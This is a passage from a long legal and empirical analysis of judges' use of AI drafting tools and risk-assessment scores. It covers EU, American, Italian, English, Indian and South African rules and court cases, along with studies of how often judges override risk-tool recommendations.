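The EU's AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. This description fits a program that drafts rulings, but not purely administrative tools such as software that removes names from judgments before publication.

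Article 6 exempts listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects unusual patterns in past decisions, or does a preparatory task. Indexing or translating a file is preparatory. A summary of the evidence is harder to classify because it also comes before the judge's assessment, but may settle the case if it leaves out an alibi. The company or public body that develops the system, called the provider, makes this classification itself and must document it. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, so a bail score based on a defendant's personal history would remain high-risk.

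The classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose. A judge who pastes a case into an ordinary chatbot may be using a product that its maker never offered to courts. If a court adopts such a chatbot for rulings, Article 25 may make the court the provider, with all of a provider's duties. These rules are much harder to apply to one judge's unapproved use.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight among three parties. Under Article 14, the *provider* must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26, the *deployer*, usually a court or justice ministry, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Those people, in practice the judges, carry out the oversight. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which Article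 14 mentions by name. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

Article 14 doesn't address how much time judges have to review the output, or whether they can be penalized for departing from it. A court that allows two minutes per case could hardly claim to have given its judges the necessary support, but a litigant would have to argue that the support was inadequate.

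All these duties concern what judges are *able* to do. A judge who is trained, knows about automation bias and has a working override button does not breach Article 14 by never pressing it in 1,000 cases. The Act's recital on courts is more demanding, since it requires final decision-making to remain "a human-driven activity", but recitals guide interpretation and create no duties of their own.

An inspector could tell from documents whether the system has an override function and whether the court trained its judges. Courts must also describe their oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and these logs might show that a judge approved 40 drafts in 40 minutes. But under Article 74, market supervision must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial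 capacity, and an authority that asked a judge why she accepted a particular draft would come close to doing so.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), explains that a type of system lawfully on the market before the new date can stay outside the duties until its design changes significantly. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 may therefore be able to use it for nearly three years before the oversight duties apply.

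### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Read literally, "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, because an official who clicks "confirm" makes the process partly human.

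The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a loan applicant after a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

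The court's main reason was that any other reading would leave a gap in protection. The lender would be responsible for the decision but unable to explain the score. The agency would not have to explain the score, although it could, because it would not be treated as having made a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

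A judge who nearly always follows a tool could fall under the same reasoning. Suppose a tool labels 100 of 1,000 defendants "high risk" and recommends release for the other 900. The judge detains 97 of the high-risk defendants and 200 of the others. Overall, the judge follows the tool in 97 + 700 = 797 cases, or about 80%, which looks fairly independent. But the judge detains 97% of the defendants labeled high risk. The German court's finding corresponds to the 97% figure, because it concerned what happens to people with bad scores.

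Even 97% does not prove that the judge drew strongly on the label. If the judge would have detained 95 of those 100 defendants anyway, the label may have changed only two outcomes. The Court of Justice did not set a threshold for "draws strongly" or a method for telling agreement from deference. That distinction may matter less for a bank, which often knows little else about an applicant, than for a judge, who has a file and has usually heard the parties.

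The comparison also weakens if the court runs the tool itself, because one institution is then responsible for both the score and the decision. The gap that concerned the Court of Justice largely disappears. The argument is strongest when an outside body, such as a probation service or a private company, sends the judge a score.

The GDPR applies to courts, but not to their criminal cases. A separate 2016 directive covers those, and its Article 11 contains a similar ban on solely automated decisions. A defendant would have to argue that the SCHUFA reading of the GDPR also applies to the directive. In either kind of case, the ban would not apply if a national law authorised the tool with suitable safeguards.

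Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. Data protection authorities have no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant would have to raise the point on appeal or with a special body inside the judiciary. The litigant might avoid this by complaining against the outside body that produced the score, because under the SCHUFA ruling the score itself can count as the decision. If the complaint succeeded, the litigant would be entitled to meaningful information about how the scoring works, but the court's judgment would not automatically be overturned.

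### Two American cases

American federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22, so limits on judges' use of scores have come largely from individual states and cases. The best-known case is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report contained high COMPAS scores, which the judge mentioned before sending him to prison for six years. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

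The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence but set conditions on using the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The report must also carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that studies have questioned whether the scores are fair to minority defendants.

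The test is whether the sentence would stand without the score. In Loomis's case, the evidence came from the sentencing judge, who said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence anyway. A judge can sincerely believe this and be wrong, because anchoring works without people noticing it. Most criminal files also contain facts that could support a range of sentences, so a judge who started from the score can still write reasons that barely mention it. The chief justice wrote in a concurring opinion that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it, though the written reasons would often look the same either way.

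In the other case, a litigant named Phillips sued a Nevada state judge for damages, alleging that she had left a ruling entirely to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, upheld the state judge's immunity in 2026. American judges are generally immune from civil liability for their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones, unless they completely lack jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human judgment is not a judicial act, and that total delegation took the judge outside her jurisdiction.

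Navarro rejected both arguments. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider, among other things, whether it is a normal part of a judge's job and whether it concerns a case before that judge. Issuing a decision in a pending case clearly qualifies, regardless of who or what did the thinking. Navarro therefore did not need to establish whether the judge had used AI, and she did not do so. She also did not rule that judges may use AI in this way. Immunity from damages does not prevent an appeal or a disciplinary complaint.

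### Rules that reserve the decision to judges

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the *magistrato*, a term that includes prosecutors, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and adopting rulings. The provision contains no test for identifying decisions that a judge made in name only.

Italy's judicial council, the CSM, has added a rule that would be easier to check. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice* reports that the council's updated guidelines open the way for judges to use Microsoft's Copilot on court documents, with mandatory human supervision, but ban the use of AI to draft rulings or the operative part, the passage that sets out the outcome. A record that Copilot wrote a draft would be enough to prove a violation, so nobody would have to work out how carefully the judge reviewed it. The CSM had practical reasons for caution, since in an April 2026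 exercise Copilot included a non-existent municipality in a list of properties, and it tended to fill gaps in its information with unsupported inferences.

The judges of England and Wales chose general principles and internal supervision. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not replace it. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

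The statement is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because judges must review the output, whereas Article 14 requires only that they be able to. But the statement is not legislation, and the checks on it come from inside the judiciary. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses new tools and uses before they go ahead. It is less clear who would check an individual judge's review of a particular draft.

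English judges are also personally responsible for everything produced in their name, according to the October 2025 guidance summarised in UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). A judge who signs an unread draft is as responsible for its mistakes as one who wrote every word. The rule gives judges a good reason to check their drafts, but it is not evidence that they did.

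India's proposal is far more detailed. An AI committee of the Supreme Court of India published the draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* on 3 June 2026 and extended the comment deadline to 15 July. In a later report on AI in Indian courts, the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft, so they do not yet appear to bind anyone. Even after adoption, they would take effect in each High Court's area only on a date chosen by its chief justice.

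Under draft regulation 20, no judgment, order or finding may result from algorithmic decision-making alone. AI output on questions of adjudication or sentencing is advisory, and the judge must evaluate it independently. Regulation 40 gives the officer who supervises an AI system full discretion to accept, modify or reject its output. Under regulation 8, officials cannot avoid accountability for a plainly wrong decision by blaming the AI.

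The draft also bans AI risk scoring in courts, including for bail, flight risk and reoffending. This removes the need to work out whether a judge deferred to a score. The ban would probably make COMPAS illegal. Kentucky's old checklist might remain legal, because the draft defines AI as a system that infers and learns from data, and an officer can add up the checklist's fixed points without one.

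Other parts of the draft are weaker. The word "alone" creates the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR. Officials must take reasonable care to verify AI output, but the responsible officer may skip this by recording reasons in writing. Someone harmed by a prohibited use can apply for a remedy, but only to the court where the system was used.

### Judge Opperman on delegation

The fullest judicial discussion of delegating a decision to AI is in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a family dispute in the High Court of South Africa in Johannesburg. A divorced couple disagreed about whether their two children should stay at a private school. An acting judge ordered that the children stay there while the father pursued an appeal. The father challenged this order before three judges.

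Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers listed errors in the acting judge's ruling. Some real cases had the wrong citations, and some quotations included passages from other judgments. A nonexistent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon", appeared in five paragraphs. The mother's lawyers accepted the list, and a senior librarian and a court researcher confirmed it.

All three judges upheld the order, and two declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. He had not yet had a chance to respond, and she thought it improper to discuss the matter with him privately.

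Opperman reviewed practice in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States, and distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". Judges may use AI to help with summaries, research, editing and drafting if they verify the output and remain responsible for the judgment. She would have found a breach of section 34 of the Constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court, if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". Handing the decision to a machine would also have broken the judge's oath.

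These remarks did not affect the result, so they do not bind later courts, but the South African law firm Webber Wentzel expects them to be persuasive. In *The right to a human judge*, the firm connects them with a Constitutional Court ruling that treats proper consideration as part of a fair hearing. On the firm's reading, a judgment is machine-made if the judge relied so heavily on AI output that the real consideration happened outside the judge's mind. This is close to the "draws strongly" test in SCHUFA, but it comes from constitutional law and concerns the judge's own reasoning.

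South African courts had already dealt with a similar question about a human assistant. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes an arbitration in which Milo, then a trainee lawyer, wrote the first draft of the arbitrator's award. The losing side complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. Its test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

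In that case the arbitrator explained his views before Milo started writing and substantially revised the draft afterwards. A language model can reverse this order by proposing an outcome before the judge has formed a view. The court's test still applies, but it is then harder to tell whose judgment the draft contains.

Opperman also considered what remedy a litigant should get when a ruling relies on false authorities. She contrasted the case with Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank, which India's Supreme Court decided on 2 July 2026. That court held that a ruling based on fabricated AI precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the result, and sent the dispute back for a fresh decision. In the Johannesburg case, both sides accepted that the acting judge's order was still valid. Opperman reconsidered the application under genuine law and reached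 the same outcome. She treated the errors as a *prima facie* case of professional misconduct, for the acting judge to answer before a disciplinary body.

The Indian test is easy to apply because anyone can look up a citation, but it does not separate human decisions from machine ones. Under it, an accurate AI draft becomes a valid decision even if the judge signs it without reading it. A judge who reasons carefully has made no decision if one invented case slips in from a clerk's memo.

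### What a litigant could prove

The tests differ in what they require from the human and in what would reveal a violation.

| Rule | What the human must do | What would reveal a violation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Be able to understand, disregard and reverse the output | Missing training or authority, or no working way to override |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Not draw strongly on an automated score, unless an exception applies | Bad scores that almost always lead to bad outcomes |
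| Loomis | Give independent reasons for the sentence | Reasons that depend on the score |
| Nevada immunity ruling | Nothing, as far as damages are concerned | Nothing, because the judge's use of AI does not matter |
| Italian law and CSM guidelines | Decide personally and not have AI draft the ruling | A record that AI drafted it |
| English position statement | Review, verify and approve every output | Obvious mistakes, or an internal inquiry |
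| India's draft regulations | Evaluate AI output independently and use no AI risk scores | A declaration of AI use, or the existence of a score |
| India's ruling on false precedents | Rely only on real authorities | One fabricated case |
| Opperman's judgment | Consider the case personally | Strong evidence of how the judge worked |

Litigants rarely have evidence of how a judge worked. Webber Wentzel point out that deliberation in South Africa is confidential, that there is no procedure for disclosing how a judge drafted a ruling, and that courts presume judges keep their oath unless cogent evidence shows otherwise. In the arbitration that Milo describes, the losing party learned who had written the first draft from the arbitrator's itemised bill, but judges don't send such bills. Opperman found no reported case in the four countries she surveyed of a judge expressly delegating the outcome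 to generative AI. This may mean that it hasn't happened, or that nobody could prove it.

Fabricated citations are the best evidence so far that a judge relied on AI without checking its work. They are public, and people rarely invent a case by accident. However, in FJL v TGO, about a dozen agreed errors did not lead to a finding of AI use. Such errors also show carelessness more than deference to the AI. Better models and automatic citation checks will remove many of them, which will make it harder to detect a judge who signs drafts unread.

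Disclosure rules would give litigants more information, but countries disagree about them. According to Webber Wentzel, English guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe their preparatory work, and under New Zealand guidance they need not disclose that they used a chatbot. CEPEJ's non-binding 2025 guidelines give parties a right to know which elements of a ruling generative AI assisted with. Media reports suggest that South Africa's draft policy would require judges to name the tool and its contribution. The Supreme Court of India's draft would require courts to declare AI use that they initiate, and to tell the parties when a tool materially assists with work such as document analysis in a way that may affect the proceedings.

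In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to inform people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people who suffer an adverse decision a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. A litigant might then learn what the system recommended and whether the judge departed from it. If the judge agreed, the disclosure would not show how carefully the judge had considered the recommendation.

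System logs could come closer to showing whether a human made the decision, since they may record when a judge opened a draft and when the judge approved it. The AI Act gives litigants no direct access to these logs, and courts may treat them as part of confidential deliberation. The minimum storage period of six months could also run out before an appeal court hears the case.

A litigant might instead try to show from past cases that the judge almost always follows the tool. But the judge may have agreed with the tool in those cases rather than deferred to it, so the litigant would also need other evidence. Such research could also be illegal in France, where a 2019 law makes it a crime to reuse judges' names from published rulings to analyse or compare how they decide.

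A claim that does not depend on AI may have a better chance. Many legal systems allow an appeal because the judge ignored a central argument, applied the wrong law or gave inadequate reasons, and the main evidence is the judgment. In FJL v TGO, the errors in the text were enough for Opperman to reconsider the application, without proof of where they came from. Such claims work against a bad ruling whoever wrote it, but offer little help against a well-reasoned draft that the judge never read.

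## How often judges depart from risk-assessment recommendations

Thousands of rulings can show how often judges depart from a tool's recommendations, though a single ruling rarely reveals whether the judge deferred to it. Most of this evidence comes from American states that attached recommendations to risk scores and recorded judges' decisions. In Kentucky and Virginia, the two best-studied states, the typical judge rejected more than half of the lenient recommendations, and the tools lost influence within a few years.

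### Kentucky's return to old habits

The economist Megan Stevenson used records of more than one million criminal cases to study Kentucky's 2011 law, which recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. According to the abstract in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), the law significantly changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly.

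Defendants can leave jail because the judge requires no bail money or because someone pays their bail. The Intercept (2020) reports Stevenson's finding that releases without bail money rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. But Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the overall release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have reached 100% if judges had always followed the recommendation. The two increases may not cover exactly the same defendants, but they suggest that many people who benefited from the recommendation would otherwise have been released once bail was paid.

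The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation for the other 63%. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, and others released almost none. A defendant's chance of getting the recommended outcome therefore depended heavily on which judge handled the case.

Recommendations can affect judges' decisions even when judges override most of them. Albright found a clear rise in lenient decisions near the cut-off under the same law, so recommendations can make judges more lenient than they would otherwise have been.

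But by the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial rise in releases without bail money had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The overall release rate fell below its starting level within a couple of years. Kentucky stopped using its original checklist in June 2013, so the change of tool may partly explain the later figures. Judges may also have reacted to bad outcomes, since missed hearings and pretrial crime increased along with releases.

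Stevenson and Doleac suspect that elections also matter. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters notice a released defendant who commits a crime far more than a detained one who would not have committed one. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors supported bail reform, jail populations fell sharply after the state introduced a risk tool. But the tool was one part of a much broader bail reform, so it's unclear how much of the difference between the states comes from how they choose judges.

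### What Virginia's judges did with the low-risk box

Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment for low-risk drug and property offenders into its sentencing guidelines, according to *Judging Risk*. The legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From July 2002, courts statewide scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses if they had no violent conviction and the guidelines called for custody. If someone scored below the cut-off, a probation officer or prosecutor ticked a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. Alternative punishment usually meant probation or another sentence outside custody, but for someone facing prison it could also mean a shorter jail term.

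Judges could easily ignore the box. They had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the box only added a lenient option to the sentences that already complied. A judge who imposed the ordinary jail term did not have to explain why.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges overrode the recommendation in 56% of cases. The share of low-risk offenders diverted ranged from about 20% for the strictest judges to almost 70% for the most lenient.

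To measure the effect of the ticked box, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were very similar, except that only the first had a ticked box. Defendants with the box were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This suggests that many of the 44% would have received a lenient sentence without the box, although that figure covers all low-risk defendants and counts some shorter jail terms as diversion.

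The tool also affected defendants who were not recommended for diversion from custody. After its introduction, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of eligible defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning, although the legislature had designed the tool only to divert people from custody.

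As a result, the overall incarceration rate hardly changed. An *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the published study covers about 64,600 felony cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004 and compares eligible defendants with ineligible ones, before and after the tool was introduced. Incarceration rose by about 1 percentage point and new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 points, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

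A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended sentence range, yet sentences fell after courts adopted it in 2001. Scores above certain cut-offs raised the top of the range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score lowered it. Even so, incarceration for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Judges may have felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score. This result is less certain than the one for nonviolent offenders because sex offenses made up only 3% of the felony cases, but it again suggests that judges responded to scores even when the form attached no recommendation to them. An override rate that counts only the form's ticked boxes does not capture this influence.

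Like Kentucky's recommendation, the low-risk box had its largest effect when it was new. The gap in sentences at the cut-off was widest in the first two fiscal years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The effect of the early training may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful. One judge compared using it to going to psychics. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of the judges always or almost always considered the results, while 38% relied mainly on judicial experience.

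### Which defendants the departures helped

Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations systematically. The *Online Appendix* compares the sentences of defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence, after adjusting for the judge and for a second estimate of the risk of reoffending. The differences, converted into percentages, are as follows.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
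|---|---|
| Young | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

The leniency towards young defendants (those under 23 in the 2019 version) shows how a judge can reject a recommendation without disputing the prediction. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison added only 9. A 20-year-old with a short record could therefore have the same score as a 40-year-old with a long one. A judge who considers young people less blameworthy will sentence the two differently, even if they are equally likely to reoffend.

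This preference limited the tool's effect. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that its arrival raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed the tool completely, the increase was 15 points. The judges' departures thus kept many young people out of custody, but worked somewhat against the tool's aim of locking up those most likely to reoffend.

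The racial gap is harder to defend. It stayed the same after the adjustment for the second risk estimate, which used race as a predictor, so better predictions by judges probably don't explain it. Facts missing from the records could still contribute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against members of another group may be responsible.

It is less clear whether the tool widened this gap. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities grew statewide. But in the courts that responded most to the tool, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, a result of borderline statistical significance. Part of this rise came from Black defendants' higher scores, and part came from judges being more willing to show leniency to high-scoring white defendants than to high-scoring Black defendants.

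Judges probably did not initiate some of these departures. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and defense had already agreed on. The judge had to approve that sentence, but the prosecutor may have been the one who disregarded the recommendation. Only about 70% of apparently eligible defendants had a risk score. Some of the others were not really eligible, but sentencing commission officials reported that people were less likely to complete the form when a plea deal had fixed the sentence. Cases without a completed form have no recommendation on file, so they are not counted as overrides.

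### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

Most judges in Pennsylvania seem not to have read the risk-assessment recommendation. Since July 2020, courts there have had a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which scores defendants from 0 to 18 on factors such as age, gender and prior convictions. If the score is low or high, the sentencing form shows the words "Additional Information", to suggest that the judge order a report on the defendant's background. For scores in between, it shows "NA". The instrument does not recommend a sentence, but the reports were meant to help judges find people suited to alternative sentences.

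For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in the state's criminal justice system, including 15 judges from five counties. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could recall it ever changing their decision. The state sentencing commission's data also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

Pruss attributes the departures more to organizational factors than to distrust of the tool. Judges already had firm habits about when to order background reports, and these habits varied by county. Some judges ordered one after every trial, while others almost never did. In many counties, including the two most populous, the reports contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant, so a tool that recommended ordering more of them was of little use.

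The sentencing commission had also removed most of the tool's content. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public statements, most of them hostile and many about racial bias. In response, it stopped showing judges the risk score and a chart that compared the defendant with others. Over half of the judges told Pruss they would have liked different information, such as how the tool worked out the risk or which sentences reduce reoffending.

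Many judges had also never learned what the tool did. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form, and one had wondered whether it would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert". Another had an online training session running in the background during the interview.

The best evidence against distrust as the main cause is that, of four judges who vocally supported other risk assessments, only one regularly consulted this one. About half of the judges worried that the tool did not account for a defendant's humanity, but they typically raised this as a secondary reason.

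Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so the true rate of use may be even lower. The reason for the low use is less certain, because a judge may find it easier to call a tool useless than to admit feeling threatened by it. Public distrust also contributed indirectly, by leading the commission to remove information that some judges would have wanted.

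An override rate would be almost meaningless here, because a judge can follow or override every "Additional Information" recommendation without reading any of them, by ordering a report in every case or in none.

Following the recommendation could also harm low-risk defendants, who might spend 60 days or more in jail waiting for a report before receiving a minor sentence. One judge refused to keep anyone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

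### Recommendations that officers have already changed

When judges do read a recommendation, it may no longer be the one the tool produced. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) used 74 interviews and visits to eight jurisdictions to study the pretrial officers who operate bail tools. Most of the interviews took place in Virginia, whose bail tool is separate from its sentencing tool. Officers there interview defendants in jail and add up points to get a risk level. A chart then combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention.

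Officers can replace this recommendation with their own if they explain why in writing. State guidelines limit such overrides to 15% of recommendations. One officer recommended detention for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released, a danger that bail tools are generally not designed to predict. Another advised against releasing people charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended. This officer preferred to let the judge overrule that advice, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency for a later crime.

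Officers also have less visible ways to change the result. Some add remarks about aggravating or mitigating circumstances, which can sway a judge without counting towards the 15% limit. Others adjust the answers that go into the score. When a defendant's score was close to a cutoff, one officer went back to the questions on employment and drug history to see whether different answers would change the recommendation, and sometimes kept the change if it seemed legitimate. Answers can also vary unintentionally. Of two officers in the same agency, one counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while the other required 30.

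These edits complicate any measure of how often judges depart from recommendations. Suppose officers openly replace 150 of 1,000 recommendations and a judge then accepts everything in the officers' reports. The judge's override rate is 0% when measured against the reports but 15% when measured against the tool's output, even though the judge changed nothing. If the officers had instead changed the answers entered into the tool, both rates would be 0% and the records would not show that anyone had intervened.

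A missing recommendation can influence judges too. A defendant who doesn't give an interview gets no score, and a public defender told Riley that courts hold this against the defendant. But pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes reported that defendants had refused interviews to avoid having to arrange them.

Kentucky leaves less room for such variation, because its current tool, the Public Safety Assessment, needs no interview and staff in state-run call centers calculate the scores. But officers there still write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, and can use these to influence the judge. Riley's interviews show how officers change recommendations but not how often, so nobody can correct the published override rates for these changes.

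### How far the evidence rules out over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk tools have had, at most, very modest effects on judges' decisions. They also find no sign that judges rely too much on the tools. If judges were developing automation bias, the tools' influence should have grown as judges got used to them, but in Virginia it shrank.

Other studies in the review support this finding. In a laboratory study of bail, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the first randomized field trial of a risk tool, judges departed from the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations about 30% of the time.

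A 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the tool. If courts would otherwise incarcerate 50 of every 100 defendants, a ratio of 0.63 means they would incarcerate about 39 with the tool. If 20 of every 100 would otherwise reoffend, a ratio of 0.85 means between 17 and 18 would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but 11 fewer people in custody out of 100 would be a considerable change if the estimate were reliable. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, however, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

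The claim that judges don't over-rely on risk tools is reasonable for the tools researchers have studied, but there are several reasons not to extend it much further.

A small overall effect can hide larger effects on individual defendants. Virginia's incarceration rate stayed level partly because lower sentences for some defendants offset higher sentences for others. The tool still made a difference to any defendant who avoided jail because a box was ticked or went to jail because it was empty.

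Most of the recommendations that judges rejected were also lenient. Virginia's judges overrode 56% of the recommendations to divert but diverted only 16% of the defendants who had no such recommendation. The 16% is not a true override rate, because the ordinary guideline sentence stayed in place for those defendants and many of their judges would have chosen custody anyway. Still, the high override rates come from cases where following the tool required leniency, so they are poor evidence that judges would resist a tool that recommended detention.

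The tools were simple and often not very accurate. Virginia's was a list of weighted questions that an official could score by hand. When one person who reoffended and one who did not were picked at random, the reoffender had the higher score only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built from much more information reached only 59%, so the low accuracy was due more to the difficulty of predicting reoffending within this group than to the checklist. Tools for bail are somewhat more accurate, at 64% to 73% in a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. Judges have good reason to give such scores limited weight, but they might respond differently to a system that was right nearly every time.

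Long-term evidence is also scarce. Virginia's records run to 2017 and the published figures for Kentucky to 2016, and few other places have followed a tool for that long. In both states the tool's influence declined, which is evidence against the fear that judges inevitably become more deferential. However, nearly all of the good studies are American, and many of the judges in them face elections or reappointment by politicians. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accept that research elsewhere could change their conclusions. They also left out tools that search the law or write documents, so their review does not show how judges treat a ruling drafted by AI.

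### Systems whose users seldom depart

By contrast, users of two systems outside the United States reportedly almost never depart from the output. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of partner violence will be attacked again, and the risk level guides what protection the victim gets. Prometea, which the public prosecution service in Buenos Aires developed, drafts legal opinions in repetitive cases.

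| | Bail and sentencing tools in Kentucky and Virginia | VioGén | Prometea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main user | Judge | Police officer | Prosecutor |
| Output | Recommendation to be lenient | Risk level tied to protective measures | Draft legal opinion |
| What departing involves | Choosing another outcome | Changing the risk level | Rewriting the draft or starting again |
| Departures | More than half for the typical judge | Reportedly very few | Reportedly very few |

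The user's job may explain part of the difference. Judges are independent, and nine of the fifteen whom Pruss interviewed volunteered that judges dislike being told what to do. Police officers and prosecutors work under superiors. The pretrial officers Riley studied are in a similar position, and their formal overrides are meant to stay below 15%. The state questioned one officer who overrode the tool very often, but never sanctioned him. Another officer refused to override the tool, believing that it gave the best results when officers applied it faithfully.

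Judges and police officers also risk blame for different choices. An American judge who follows a lenient recommendation may be blamed if the defendant commits a crime, so departing from it is often safer for the judge. A police officer runs a similar risk by lowering a victim's risk level below the recommended one. This would discourage officers from lowering the level but not from raising it, so it can't fully explain why they rarely change it in either direction.

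The form of the output probably matters more with Prometea. A prosecutor who disagrees with its draft has to write a replacement, while a judge who disagrees with a ticked box only has to choose a different sentence. The extra time matters most in offices with many similar cases, which are the most likely to adopt such a system. But the law is also most settled in such cases, so a good draft should seldom need a different outcome.

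## Whether judges' departures improve decisions

When judges depart from a risk tool's recommendation, they may correct a mistake or make a worse decision. Two studies of American bail courts have tried to measure which is more common. In one city, most judges' departures made decisions worse. In a Wisconsin county, the tool deciding alone would have done worse than the judges. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared judges against different baselines.

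### The case against judges' predictions

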